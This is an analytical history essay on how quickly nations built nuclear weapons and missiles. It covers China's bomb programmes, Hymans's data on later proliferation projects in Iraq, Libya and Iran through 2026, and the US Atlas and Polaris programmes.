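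The Soviet Union agreed to help China create a nuclear programme. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts six nuclear agreements between the two countries from 1955 to 1958. Shen and Xia argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed in 1954 to help with peaceful nuclear energy only because he wanted Mao's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death. In an October 1957 agreement, he went much further and promised China a prototype bomb. Soviet engineers also helped build China's nuclear sites, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). The most important were a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan and a weapons research base modelled on a Soviet one.

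Then the alliance broke down. Shen and Xia say that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 unnerved the Soviet leaders. In June 1959, when construction was at its height at many of the main sites, the Soviets wrote that they would not deliver the bomb, and by August 1960 they had recalled all their specialists. The Chinese named their bomb 596 after the month of the letter.

The withdrawal came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise at once, which caused a famine that killed 20 to 30 million people. Work at the weapons base slowed drastically. In 1961 some officials questioned whether China could afford to continue, but Mao insisted on it.

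In China, as in the Soviet Union, producing the fissile material took longer than designing the bomb. China also lacked the resources to pursue parallel approaches. In April 1960 it chose to concentrate on enriched uranium because its plutonium reactor was far from finished, so the bomb depended on the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Theorists submitted a preliminary design in March 1963, and in November engineers carried out a full rehearsal without the uranium. Lanzhou produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, and China tested the bomb on 16 October.

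The figure of nine years depends heavily on the starting point. In a review of Hymans's own book, Carnegie Endowment (2013) says that China succeeded after "about half a decade", which fits a count from the Soviet letter of June 1959. There is a good case for a date in between. Mao made his decision in 1955, and spending on science rose about sixfold the following year, but nuclear weapons did not get priority over the rest of the economy until the guidelines of July 1958. If commitment requires priority as well as money, China took six years and three months, not much longer than Britain.

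Opinions also differ on how much the Soviet help mattered. Soviet officials claimed that it saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that China never depended on it, and notes that the Soviet Union failed to hand over the promised designs for a research reactor. But the article also says that Soviet staff supervised the reactor's construction and got its equipment working. The Lanzhou plant is stronger evidence that the help mattered, since it produced the uranium for the first bomb and Soviet engineers had helped to build it. The aid probably helped most with building factories, which had slowed every other country down.

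That is compatible with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), which rejects the common American belief that China succeeded mainly by imitation and by stealing American secrets. The evidence for direct leaks is uncertain. According to the museum's history, Qian spent the summer of 1959 going over the Nagasaki bomb's design with Fuchs, who had moved to East Germany after leaving a British prison. Other accounts say only that the two met.

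### Nie Rongzhen and the scientists

China's scientists also suffered under their own government. In 1957 Mao launched a campaign against "rightists", and officials labelled 30 per cent of Peking University's physics graduates as such and sent them to the countryside. By the early 1960s some of the people working on the bomb were starving.

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, the army commander in charge of the programme, tried to protect its experts. Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* describes how Nie valued expertise above political reliability, which was unusual in Mao's China, and liked to call himself a servant of the experts. He left technical decisions to them and concentrated on organisation. He later wrote this arrangement into rules, the "Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work", so that it did not depend on his goodwill alone. Senior politicians, including Premier Zhou Enlai, also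 shielded the programme. When radicals began persecuting its staff during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 against supposed enemies within the state, Nie travelled to the site and stopped them.

Hymans thinks this kind of professional independence explains why all the early nuclear projects ran well, including Stalin's. The Soviet evidence is mixed, because scientists there had independence only as long as they were useful. Beria kept a representative in every nuclear plant, and the scientists believed their lives depended on the first test. But when investigators targeted a physicist who had publicly defended genetics, Khariton told Beria he needed the man, and Beria left him alone.

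China tested its bomb three years ahead of its target, and Hymans gives Nie most of the credit. He argues that with a merely competent manager, China would not have had a bomb when the Cultural Revolution began, and would probably still have lacked one when it ended ten years later. He points to the nuclear submarine project, which the Cultural Revolution badly disrupted. The second part of his claim is doubtful, because the bomb programme tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution. But scientists who had already given Mao an atomic bomb may have been safer than scientists who had not.

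### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be hundreds of times as powerful. All five countries went on to build one, and China took the least time. The table counts from calendar month to calendar month.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 months |
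| Soviet Union, earlier date | August 1949 | August 1953 | 48 months |
| Soviet Union, later date | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 months |
| China, earlier date | October 1964 | December 1966 | 26 months |
| China, later date | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 months |

The Soviet test of 1953 used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission, so Ord regards the 1955 test as the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, counts the test of December 1966 as China's first, because it proved that the principle worked, though at a deliberately reduced yield of 122 kilotons. Western writers usually count the full-scale bomb of June 1967, which yielded 3.3 megatons.

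Comparisons should apply one standard throughout. If the Soviet test of 1953 counts, so should the Chinese test of May 1966, which used the same general type of bomb, and China's interval then falls to 19 months. If only a full-scale weapon counts, China still comes first, at 32 months compared with the Soviet Union's 75.

These intervals exaggerate the differences, though, because some governments waited before they committed. President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, and American scientists tested one 34 months later. Stalin signed the Soviet decrees that February, 42 months before the 1953 test and 69 months before the 1955 one. China's leaders approved a target date in February 1965, 22 months before the reduced test and 28 months before the full-scale one. Measured from commitment to a full-scale test, China was only six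 months faster than the United States. The rest of its lead came from starting soon after its first atomic test, whereas the Americans waited four and a half years.

### How China organised the second race

China also moved quickly because its theorists had begun long before 1965. Zhang, a physicist at Harvard who draws largely on Chinese memoirs and official histories, dates the work from December 1960, almost four years before the atomic test. The minister in charge of the nuclear industry thought hydrogen bomb research could not wait for the atomic bomb, but he did not want to distract the people building one. He and Qian set up a separate theory group, which grew to nearly 40 people, at another institute. When the weapons institute finished its atomic bomb design in 1963, some of its theorists moved to the hydrogen bomb while the factories were still making the first atomic bomb.

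Foreign information gave the Chinese designers little help. The weapons institute spent about a year on a Soviet model that turned out to be a dead end. Its staff then borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library and found one relevant sentence, which credited the physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea but did not describe it. Zhang says that China built the bomb without foreign help. This seems fair for the central idea but too strong for the programme as a whole, since Soviet experts had helped design the plant that made the fusion fuel.

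In November 1964 Zhou asked when a hydrogen bomb would be ready, and the minister told him three to five years. Zhou said five was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. In January 1965 the ministry merged the two groups of theorists, and in February it chose 1968 as the target because that would make China the fastest of the nuclear powers.

Five months of failed ideas followed. In July the programme's leaders divided the work so that some of it could proceed without a breakthrough. One group prepared an improved atomic bomb for testing in 1966, and two others kept looking for a way to make a true hydrogen bomb. That September more than 50 researchers went to Shanghai to use its computers, working in shifts around the clock for about 100 days. The physicist Yu Min, whose official task was to enlarge the existing design, found the principle they needed within weeks. Programmers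 took a week to write the software for checking part of his scheme, a job that normally took one or two months.

In December 1965, a month after Yu presented his idea, a deputy minister made it the main line of work and kept the older design as a backup. Yu later said this quick decision saved the project, because the Cultural Revolution began a few months later and would have delayed it. This is a participant's judgment in hindsight, but the timing supports it, and the upheaval did slow the design of the next test device.

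The programme then carried out three tests in a fixed order. The improved atomic bomb of May 1966 tested the theorists' calculations about fusion fuel. The reduced test of December 1966 used a spare tower from the first atomic test and proved the new principle. After it worked, the leaders cancelled the backup and used its parts, including the outer casing, in the full-scale bomb. Most of that bomb's design came from the December device.

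China planned the last test for 1 October 1967. In January one of the senior scientists speculated that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year, and the programme brought its deadline forward to 1 July. Zhang reports that "being ahead of France" became a slogan and helped calm the political quarrels that had begun to divide the theorists. China dropped the bomb from an aircraft on 17 June. France first tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

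## Why did nuclear projects begun after 1970 take longer and fail more often?

The first five nuclear powers all tested a bomb within ten years of deciding to build one. Hymans found that seven countries began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 and that all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more began projects between 1970 and 2010. Only three of those succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Most analysts had expected later projects to go faster, because by 1970 much of the science was public and many countries had research reactors.

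### The seventeen projects

Hymans took most of his cases from a dataset by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. He included only countries whose leaders had decided to pursue the bomb, and left out those that only explored the idea, such as Nazi Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. He usually measured a project's length up to its first successful test, but in some cases up to when the country had usable bombs without a test, or gave up.

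| Start | Country | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | Bomb | 3 |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | Bomb | 4 |
| 1946 | Britain | Bomb | 6 |
| 1954 | France | Bomb | 6 |
| 1955 | China | Bomb | 9 |
| 1958 | Israel | Bomb | 15 |
| 1964 | India | Bomb | 10 |
| 1970 | Libya | Abandoned | 33 |
| 1970 | South Korea | Abandoned | 8 |
| 1972 | Pakistan | Bomb | 18 |
| 1974 | South Africa | Bomb | 5 |
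| 1974 | Yugoslavia | Abandoned | 13 |
| 1978 | Brazil | Abandoned | 12 |
| 1980 | North Korea | Bomb | 29 |
| 1982 | Iraq | Abandoned | 9 |
| 1985 | Iran | Uncertain | 26 by 2011 |
| 2001 | Syria | Abandoned | 6 |

The average of 17 years is based on three very different countries, and it changes a lot if one of them is excluded or if the time is measured to a different event.

| Change to Hymans's figures | Average for the later successes |
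|---|---|
| None | 17.3 years |
| Leave out North Korea | 11.5 years |
| Leave out Pakistan | 17 years |
| Leave out South Africa | 23.5 years |
| Count North Korea's failed test of 2006 | 16.3 years |
| Wait for Pakistan's first test, in 1998 | 20 years |

North Korea's 29 years also include the period from 1994 to 2002, when it froze its plutonium production under an agreement with the United States. Even so, every average in the table is longer than the early projects' average of 7.6 years, calculated from the individual figures. The later successes took longer, but three cases are too few to show how much longer.

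The drop in the success rate is harder to explain by chance. If the seven projects that have not produced a bomb were distributed at random among the 17 projects, all seven would be in the later group only about once in 160 tries. If Iran is excluded because its outcome is uncertain, the chance is about one in 95.

That calculation depends on the list of projects, which may overstate early success. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland did some work and stopped, but Hymans doesn't count them as failures because he regards their work as exploratory. Singh and Way had also classed Yugoslavia's work as exploratory, but Hymans moved it to the dedicated group because President Tito directly ordered a bomb in 1974. If Germany, Sweden and Switzerland counted as failures, the early success rate would fall from seven out of seven to seven out of ten, still well above the later rate of three out of ten.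 Hymans says that other researchers' lists show the same trends.

### Leaders and their scientists

Hymans's 2013 essay starts its explanation with how a state is run, using two terms associated with the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and habits discourage a leader from overruling officials on technical questions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power belongs to one man and the people around him, and the bureaucracy practically expects him to interfere.

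Scientists in the first kind of state control their own work and can base decisions on evidence. In the second kind, leaders tend to reward loyalty over competence, and scientists lose the sense of common purpose that makes people work carefully for years. Hymans adds that the more such a leader wants the bomb, the more he is likely to meddle. If Hymans is right, a leader's determination can slow a project, even though governments expect a crash programme to speed it up.

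Most of the early projects belonged to developed countries with strong institutions, and most of the later ones did not. China was an exception, and Hymans attributes its success to Nie Rongzhen's protection of his experts. India was also a developing country, but it had inherited a strong civil service from British rule, and it tested a device ten years after starting. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because India was the only one of the 17 countries that already had separated fissile material when it started. Making that material had taken the Soviet Union and China most of their time, so ten years was rather slow for India.

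### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq is Hymans's main example of a project that its own government ruined. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building. The attack angered Iraq's scientists, who responded enthusiastically when Saddam Hussein ordered them to build a bomb.

Iraq's scientists at first made slow progress with electromagnetic separation, a method the Manhattan Project had used. In May 1987 Hussein Kamel, a cousin of Saddam's, took over the program. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs's 2013 review of Hymans's book, Kamel abruptly switched the effort to gas centrifuges. To make up the lost time he bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny, and he frightened the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. Hymans told Keck in an interview (*Jacques E. C. Hymans*) that the staff split into warring factions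 that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel launched a crash programme to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that France and Russia had supplied. The programme had made almost no progress when the war ended it in 1991. After nearly a decade and about a billion dollars, Iraq had produced tiny amounts of enriched uranium but no highly enriched uranium.

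Hymans takes the billion dollars Iraq spent as evidence that it did not fail for lack of money. But American consumer prices rose about sixfold between 1945 and the mid-1980s, so in real terms Iraq spent less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project cost. This comparison weakens his argument less because centrifuges need far less money and power than the wartime methods, but Iraq may still have been trying to do the job cheaply.

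The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes through archives and interviews for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), and she disagrees with Hymans about what went wrong. In an article for War on the Rocks, she writes that scientists mostly ran these programmes without interference from Saddam or Muammar Gaddafi. Neither leader knew any nuclear science, and their scientists told them only selected facts. The scientists themselves often did not know what they were supposed to be doing. According to Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016), she argues that both men had weakened the state to secure their own power, and so could neither manage nor monitor their programmes.

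Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame weak institutions, but Hymans's account implies that a dictator should leave his scientists alone, while Braut-Hegghammer's implies that he needs officials who can tell him when their work is in trouble. Her account seems to fit Iraq better before 1987, and his seems to fit better afterwards. Kamel's takeover may even have been Saddam's attempt to control a programme he couldn't monitor.

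They also disagree about how close Iraq came. Braut-Hegghammer told a seminar in Vienna that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, according to VCDNP (2017), the research centre that hosted her. Hymans thinks Iraq was nowhere near a breakthrough. He adds that the invasion came from Saddam's needs and personality, so it makes little sense to imagine the project without the invasion. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq would count as a success rather than a failure, but its project would still have taken between 9 and 17 years.

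### Treaties and export controls

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, just as the slowdown began. Almost every country has joined it, and all but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Hymans attributes only a little of the slowdown to the treaty. Projects were already running slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, but the treaty's inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s. Inspectors found Iraq's huge secret project only after the Gulf War of 1991.

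Still, treaty membership matches the results fairly well. Pakistan and South Africa had not joined when they built their bombs, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Of the seven projects that failed to produce a bomb, all but Brazil's were in countries that belonged to the treaty for at least part of the time. Membership may have slowed these countries by forcing them to hide their work and buy through middlemen. The desire for a bomb may also have affected membership, since a government determined to build one had good reason to stay out.

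Export controls have a mixed record. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied how twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge and concluded that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. MIT News reports his finding that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes, but controls may still have slowed them. Some of what Hymans calls mismanagement in Iraq was dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers, and export controls are one reason a government has to deal with such suppliers. Hymans concedes that controls and inspections have had an effect in recent years.

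Libya got around the controls but still didn't build a bomb. It bought a complete kit for an industrial centrifuge plant, along with bomb blueprints, from A. Q. Khan's network. Khan had learned about centrifuges while working for a European consortium and had taken the knowledge home to Pakistan. When Libya gave up in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Braut-Hegghammer says Libya struggled above all to find people to do the work, although its officials believed they were only five years from a bomb.

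From the early 1950s, Yugoslavia sent many young scientists and engineers to train in the West. Thousands of technical workers later left the country for good, including several of Tito's original nuclear advisers, and some who stayed worked against the bomb. Two Yugoslav engineers went on to run the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) department that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

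### Air strikes

Nobody bombed the nuclear sites of the first seven countries while they were building their first weapons, but since 1980 force has helped to end two of the ten later projects. War stopped Iraq's project in 1991, and an Israeli strike destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. Hymans codes both projects as abandoned, though neither government chose freely to stop. He acknowledges that some questions about Syria remain open.

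It is less clear whether the earlier strike on Osirak delayed Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In her view, Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb ten years later.

### Weaker industry

The early Soviet and Chinese projects spent more time on mines and factories than on design, which suggests that a country with little industry would be slow however well it treated its scientists. But Hymans rejects poverty as the explanation because average income per person was considerably higher in the countries that failed than in those that succeeded. China and Pakistan were two of the poorest countries to build a bomb.

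Income is a poor measure of industrial capacity, though. Oil made Libya much richer than China without giving it machine shops or engineers. A better test would compare countries' ability to make precision equipment, which Hymans's income figures don't measure. The later countries also didn't simply choose a harder route, since both plutonium and highly enriched uranium have worked. Six of the successful countries made their first bomb from plutonium, three used highly enriched uranium, and the United States used both.

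South Africa was the only one of the later countries that Hymans calls truly efficient. It finished in five years, faster than Britain or France. Its success doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because it had nearly every advantage at once: its own uranium mines, a substantial industrial base, capable technical institutions and no treaty obligations.

### Countries that never fully committed

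Hymans counts a project's length from the leader's decision, which can come years before the state commits to the project. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the Iraqi and Libyan projects failed mainly because neither leader put the bomb first. If so, the two states may never have committed at all, and we can learn little about how fast they could have gone by comparing them with the Manhattan Project.

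Hymans counters that France's leaders also wavered. Several prime ministers tried to set aside the decision that Pierre Mendès France made in December 1954, yet France tested a bomb in under six years. Strong and steady demand from the top is therefore not essential. But French engineers kept working through the political hesitation, and a country with fewer of them might not have managed the same.

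Lisa Langdon Koch's *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) treats a nuclear programme as a series of choices to speed up or turn back. Liang (2024), in *July/August 2024 Books of Note*, describes the path as halting. Koch stresses how much freedom nuclear agencies have and how far the military takes part in decisions, but gives equal weight to the growing outside constraints on such programmes. On this view, Hymans's table includes time when a government had chosen to go slowly.

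Some governments have deliberately stopped just short of building a bomb. Volpe (2015) observes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that only a handful of countries have ever acquired the technology to make fissile material, and that for five decades they have usually delayed or forgone building a bomb. A country that stops at this stage can bargain with its neighbours and the great powers while avoiding much of the punishment that a test would bring.

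Weak institutions probably explain much of what happened in Iraq and Libya, but 17 cases are too few to show that institutional weakness is the main cause of the whole slowdown. The later projects also had less industry to draw on, met more resistance from abroad and were often a lower priority for their governments, and these handicaps tended to occur together.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's is the only project whose outcome Hymans left open. He dates its start to 1985, 41 years ago, and if Iran tested a bomb tomorrow, the average time for the later successful projects would rise to about 23 years. He suspected that Iran's best scientists were reluctant to build a bomb for its clerical rulers, but he had only circumstantial evidence. Iran denies seeking a bomb. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, while Israel and some experts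 believe it secretly continued parts of the effort.

Iran continued to enrich uranium. In 2012 it was enriching to 20 per cent, and Hymans warned that going from there to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb was harder than many commentators claimed. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. American analysts thought it could build a weapon in three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*.

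Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days that month, and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. The American estimate rose to between nine months and a year. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and wound down after a truce in April, but the estimate did not change. Most of the American attacks had hit conventional military targets, and Iran still had its uranium, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

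The strikes of 2025 therefore delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months, by the attackers' own estimate. The delay may be longer, because Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, said that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". That loss is hard to quantify. Hymans predicted in 2013 that an attack would unite Iran's scientists behind the bomb and so speed up its development, and nobody outside Iran can yet tell whether he was right.

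Outsiders know less about Iran's nuclear programme now than they did before the bombing. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the highly enriched uranium was. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 bombing began (Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September, the same month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At the end of November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn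 the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran's 41 years are a poor measure of how long a determined state needs, because there is no public evidence that its government has decided to finish a bomb. An estimate of nine months to a year counts from that decision, so the lack of a known Iranian bomb almost a year and a half after the 2025 strikes doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Iran does show that a country can spend decades acquiring the means to make a bomb and still stop within months of having one. It remains unknown whether bad management, foreign pressure or its leaders' caution did most to keep Iran from finishing.

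## How did the United States build missiles and reach the Moon within a decade?

Between 1954 and 1969 the United States built several kinds of long-range nuclear missile and landed people on the Moon. It had no world war to justify the effort, so these programmes are a better guide than the Manhattan Project to what a government can do in something like peacetime.

Atlas was the first American intercontinental missile, and Minuteman replaced it. Polaris, launched from submarines, had a shorter range. The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, the R-7, also put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. Most of the Air Force dates below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964).

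| Programme | Commitment | First flight test | First success | Initial capability | Commitment to first success | Commitment to initial capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | May 1954 | June 1957 | November 1958 | October 1959 | 4 years 6 months | 5 years 5 months |
| R-7 | May 1954 | May 1957 | August 1957 | January 1960 | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Polaris | December 1956 | September 1958 | July 1960 | November 1960 | 3 years 7 months | 3 years 11 months |
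| Minuteman | February 1958 | February 1961 | February 1961 | October 1962 | 3 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Apollo | May 1961 | November 1967 | July 1969 | – | 8 years 2 months | – |

For Atlas and the R-7, first success means a full-range flight. For Polaris, it means a launch from a submerged submarine, and for Minuteman, a flight in which every stage worked. For Apollo, it means the Moon landing, and the flight test refers to its Saturn V rocket.

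Two of the starting dates are debatable. The Air Force put Atlas ahead of all its other programmes in May 1954, but President Eisenhower made it a national priority only in September 1955. Minuteman received approval for research and development in February 1958 and the highest national priority in September 1959. Counting from the later dates, Atlas took about four years to reach initial capability and Minuteman about three.

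Moscow and Washington committed to their first intercontinental missiles in the same month. The Soviet R-7 flew its full range 15 months before the American Atlas, although its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. It entered service slightly later than Atlas, but American intelligence could not tell this at the time. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* assumed that the Soviet missile had been ready by 1 January 1960, though its analysts had not positively identified any operational launch site beyond the test range. The R-7 needed a launch pad as huge as the missile itself, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of them.

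### Why Atlas started late

The Army Air Forces first became interested in an intercontinental missile in 1945. The aircraft maker Convair won a study contract the next year and lost it in the budget cuts of 1947. According to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, Convair then spent $3 million of its own money to continue the work until the Air Force resumed funding in January 1951. Even then, the Air Force preferred pilotless aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009) puts spending on two of these, Snark and Navaho, at more than $450 million over four years, compared with $26.2 million for the ballistic missile. As late as October 1953, the Air Force approved a plan that would have kept Convair's missile, Atlas, in development until after 1964.

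After Sputnik, critics blamed the Truman and Eisenhower administrations for this delay, but if the Air Force had committed to Convair's design in 1951, it would probably have spent several years on a missile it no longer needed. That design stood 160 feet tall and had five or seven large engines because early nuclear warheads were very heavy. Work on the hydrogen bomb then showed that much lighter warheads would soon be possible. In 1954 Convair redesigned Atlas around one of these, which cut the missile's weight from 440,000 to 240,000 pounds and its engines from five to three.

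In February 1954, a committee under John von Neumann, who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, urged the Air Force to move faster by relaxing its performance requirements and completely reorganising the programme. The committee expected this to take five to six years according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or six to eight according to the Warren Museum. The first missiles went on alert five years and eight months after the report.

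### Schriever's separate organisation

In July 1954 the Air Force opened an office in Inglewood, California, called the Western Development Division, and put Brigadier General Bernard Schriever in charge. He hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the engineering across all the contractors, instead of handing the whole missile to one aircraft company as the Air Force usually did. Its contract barred it from making missile parts, so it had less reason to favour its own products. The aircraft industry resented the arrangement and lobbied against it.

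Schriever still needed approval from many officials in Washington. In November 1955 the Pentagon adopted the Gillette Procedures, which cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to 10. According to the Air Force's official history (Neufeld, 1990), Schriever's plans then went to one committee in the Air Force and one in the office of the Secretary of Defense. Only the president could now lower the programme's priority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Missile Program* notes that this priority brought in money before anyone had shown that the weapon would work.

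The shorter chain of command saved Schriever a lot of time on approvals, but it did not get him all the money he wanted. For fiscal year 1958 his office asked for $1.672 billion for its missiles. The Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, sent the plan back, and Schriever reduced the request to $1.335 billion, a little under 0.3 per cent of GDP, by giving up 40 Atlas missiles and slowing work on the backup missile, Titan. In the summer of 1957 the Pentagon also limited contractors' overtime and suspended production of two medium-range missiles. The Soviet launch of Sputnik led it to reverse most of these cost-saving measures within months.

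Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the work the largest military development programme the country had ever undertaken in peacetime. By 1959 Atlas employed 33,000 people, about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak. *The Day of the Atlas* puts the cost of Atlas at $8 billion, about a quarter of it for the missile and the rest for launch facilities. That is more than four times the cost of the atomic bomb, without adjusting for inflation. The Air Force could hardly have spent that much by 1959, since it planned to spend only $1.335 billion on all its ballistic missiles in fiscal year 1958. The figure probably includes bases it finished later.

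### Testing and building at once

Like Groves and Rickover, Schriever relied on concurrency, and he extended it to building bases and training crews. Convair began making Atlas parts in February 1955, a month after signing the development contract. Construction of the first Atlas launch facilities, at Camp Cooke in California, started in May 1957, before the first Atlas flight, which failed that June.

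The engineers reduced the risk by testing the Atlas missile in steps. The first version, Atlas A, had only two of the three engines and a dummy nose cone. Eight were launched, and six blew up or had to be destroyed. Atlas B added the third engine and a nose cone that separated, and in November 1958 one flew the full range.

Atlas D, the version meant for service, failed in its first three flights in the spring of 1959. According to one account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the fifth Atlas in a row exploded six months before the planned operational date. The Secretary of Defense called in Schriever and the contractors to discuss the problem. Atlas D first flew successfully on 28 July. Air Force crews received their first launch site on 1 September, fired a missile from it eight days later with the contractor's help, and had three armed missiles on alert by 31 October. The missiles could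 be deployed this soon because construction of the launch sites had begun before testing was finished.

The first alert came close to the committee's forecast, but the Air Force had far fewer missiles than planned. In December 1955 it had ordered that 120 be in place on three bases by January 1960, but at the end of 1959 it had six.

The Air Force developed Thor, a medium-range missile, alongside Atlas and in even less time. Air & Space Forces Magazine calculates that Thor took three and a half years from the start of the programme to the first squadron, compared with the usual eight to ten. Thor borrowed heavily from Atlas and needed only about a quarter of its range.

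### Two of everything

Eisenhower approved a main missile and a backup at each range: Atlas and Titan for intercontinental distances, Thor and the Army's Jupiter for shorter ones. The Air Force hired rival companies for many of the parts. General Electric and AVCO both developed nose cones, for instance, and the programme paid for two kinds of guidance. When officials complained about the expense, Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's civilian head of research, replied that parallel development protected against failure and saved time through competition.

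Titan turned out to be unnecessary as insurance against Atlas failing. Its first squadron entered service in May 1962, two and a half years after the first Atlas went on alert, so Titan could not have met the original date if Atlas had failed. It might still have been useful in other ways. When the Air Force considered cancelling Titan in 1956, Schriever argued that this would delay Atlas, because the two missiles shared so much of their testing.

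The Pentagon kept two medium-range missile programs, Thor and Jupiter, after the duplication had served its purpose. Both missiles worked, and in November 1957 the Pentagon ordered the Air Force to deploy both. Air Force leaders protested that this wasted time and money, but after Sputnik no Secretary of Defense wanted to be seen cancelling a missile.

### Polaris and the less ambitious first version

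The Navy started late on ballistic missiles, and in 1955 the Pentagon would not pay for a fifth missile. So the Navy joined the Army's Jupiter programme and set up a Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn to put Jupiter on ships. The office, like Rickover's nuclear branch, had a single purpose and unusual independence. Gates's *Early Dahlgren Roles in the Submarine Launched Ballistic Missile System Development* explains that Raborn avoided the Navy's own laboratories where he could, because they answered to other parts of the Navy.

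Jupiter used liquid oxygen, which boils away and is dangerous in a submarine. Raborn wanted solid fuel, but the first solid-fuelled design weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a submarine could have carried only four. At a summer study in 1956, the physicist Edward Teller asked why the Navy was designing a 1965 weapon with 1958 technology. He predicted that warheads would soon be much lighter. The Atomic Energy Commission backed his forecast in September, and the Navy designed a missile around a warhead that did not yet exist. The missile weighed about 30,000 pounds, and a submarine could carry 16. FAS's *SLBM* dates the official start of Polaris to 8 December 1956, when the Secretary of Defense let the Navy drop Jupiter and build the new missile.

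The Navy's original schedule, according to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*, called for an interim missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles to go to sea by January 1963. Submarines would have to surface to fire it. The full version, with a range of 1,500 nautical miles and underwater launch, would follow by January 1965. After Sputnik the Navy moved the dates up to June 1961 and April 1962, which it could do because it accepted the shorter range. Engineers adapted the interim design, at first intended only for flight tests, so that a submarine could fire it underwater, and called it the A1.

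USS *George Washington* left on the first patrol with A1 missiles on 15 November 1960. The A2, which had the range that the Navy originally wanted, entered service in June 1962, according to *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris*. By accepting a range 300 nautical miles shorter, the Navy got Polaris to sea 19 months earlier. The A2 also reused the A1's first-stage design, made longer but with the same fuel.

The programme took similar shortcuts elsewhere. The Navy lengthened an attack submarine, *Scorpion*, to make room for the missiles (Hernandez, 2026, *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years*). No available computer was small and reliable enough to aim them from a submarine, so the Navy's laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, did much of the calculation on land, and *George Washington* sailed with some 300,000 printed target cards.

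Polaris also drew on work done before its official start. *Nautilus* had already shown that a nuclear submarine worked. In 1945 Levering Smith, a Navy officer who later became the technical director of Polaris, persuaded a powder company to take over a wartime rocket laboratory that was about to close. The laboratory made solid-fuelled motors by a casting process that engineers could scale up, and it later built the second-stage motor of the Polaris A2.

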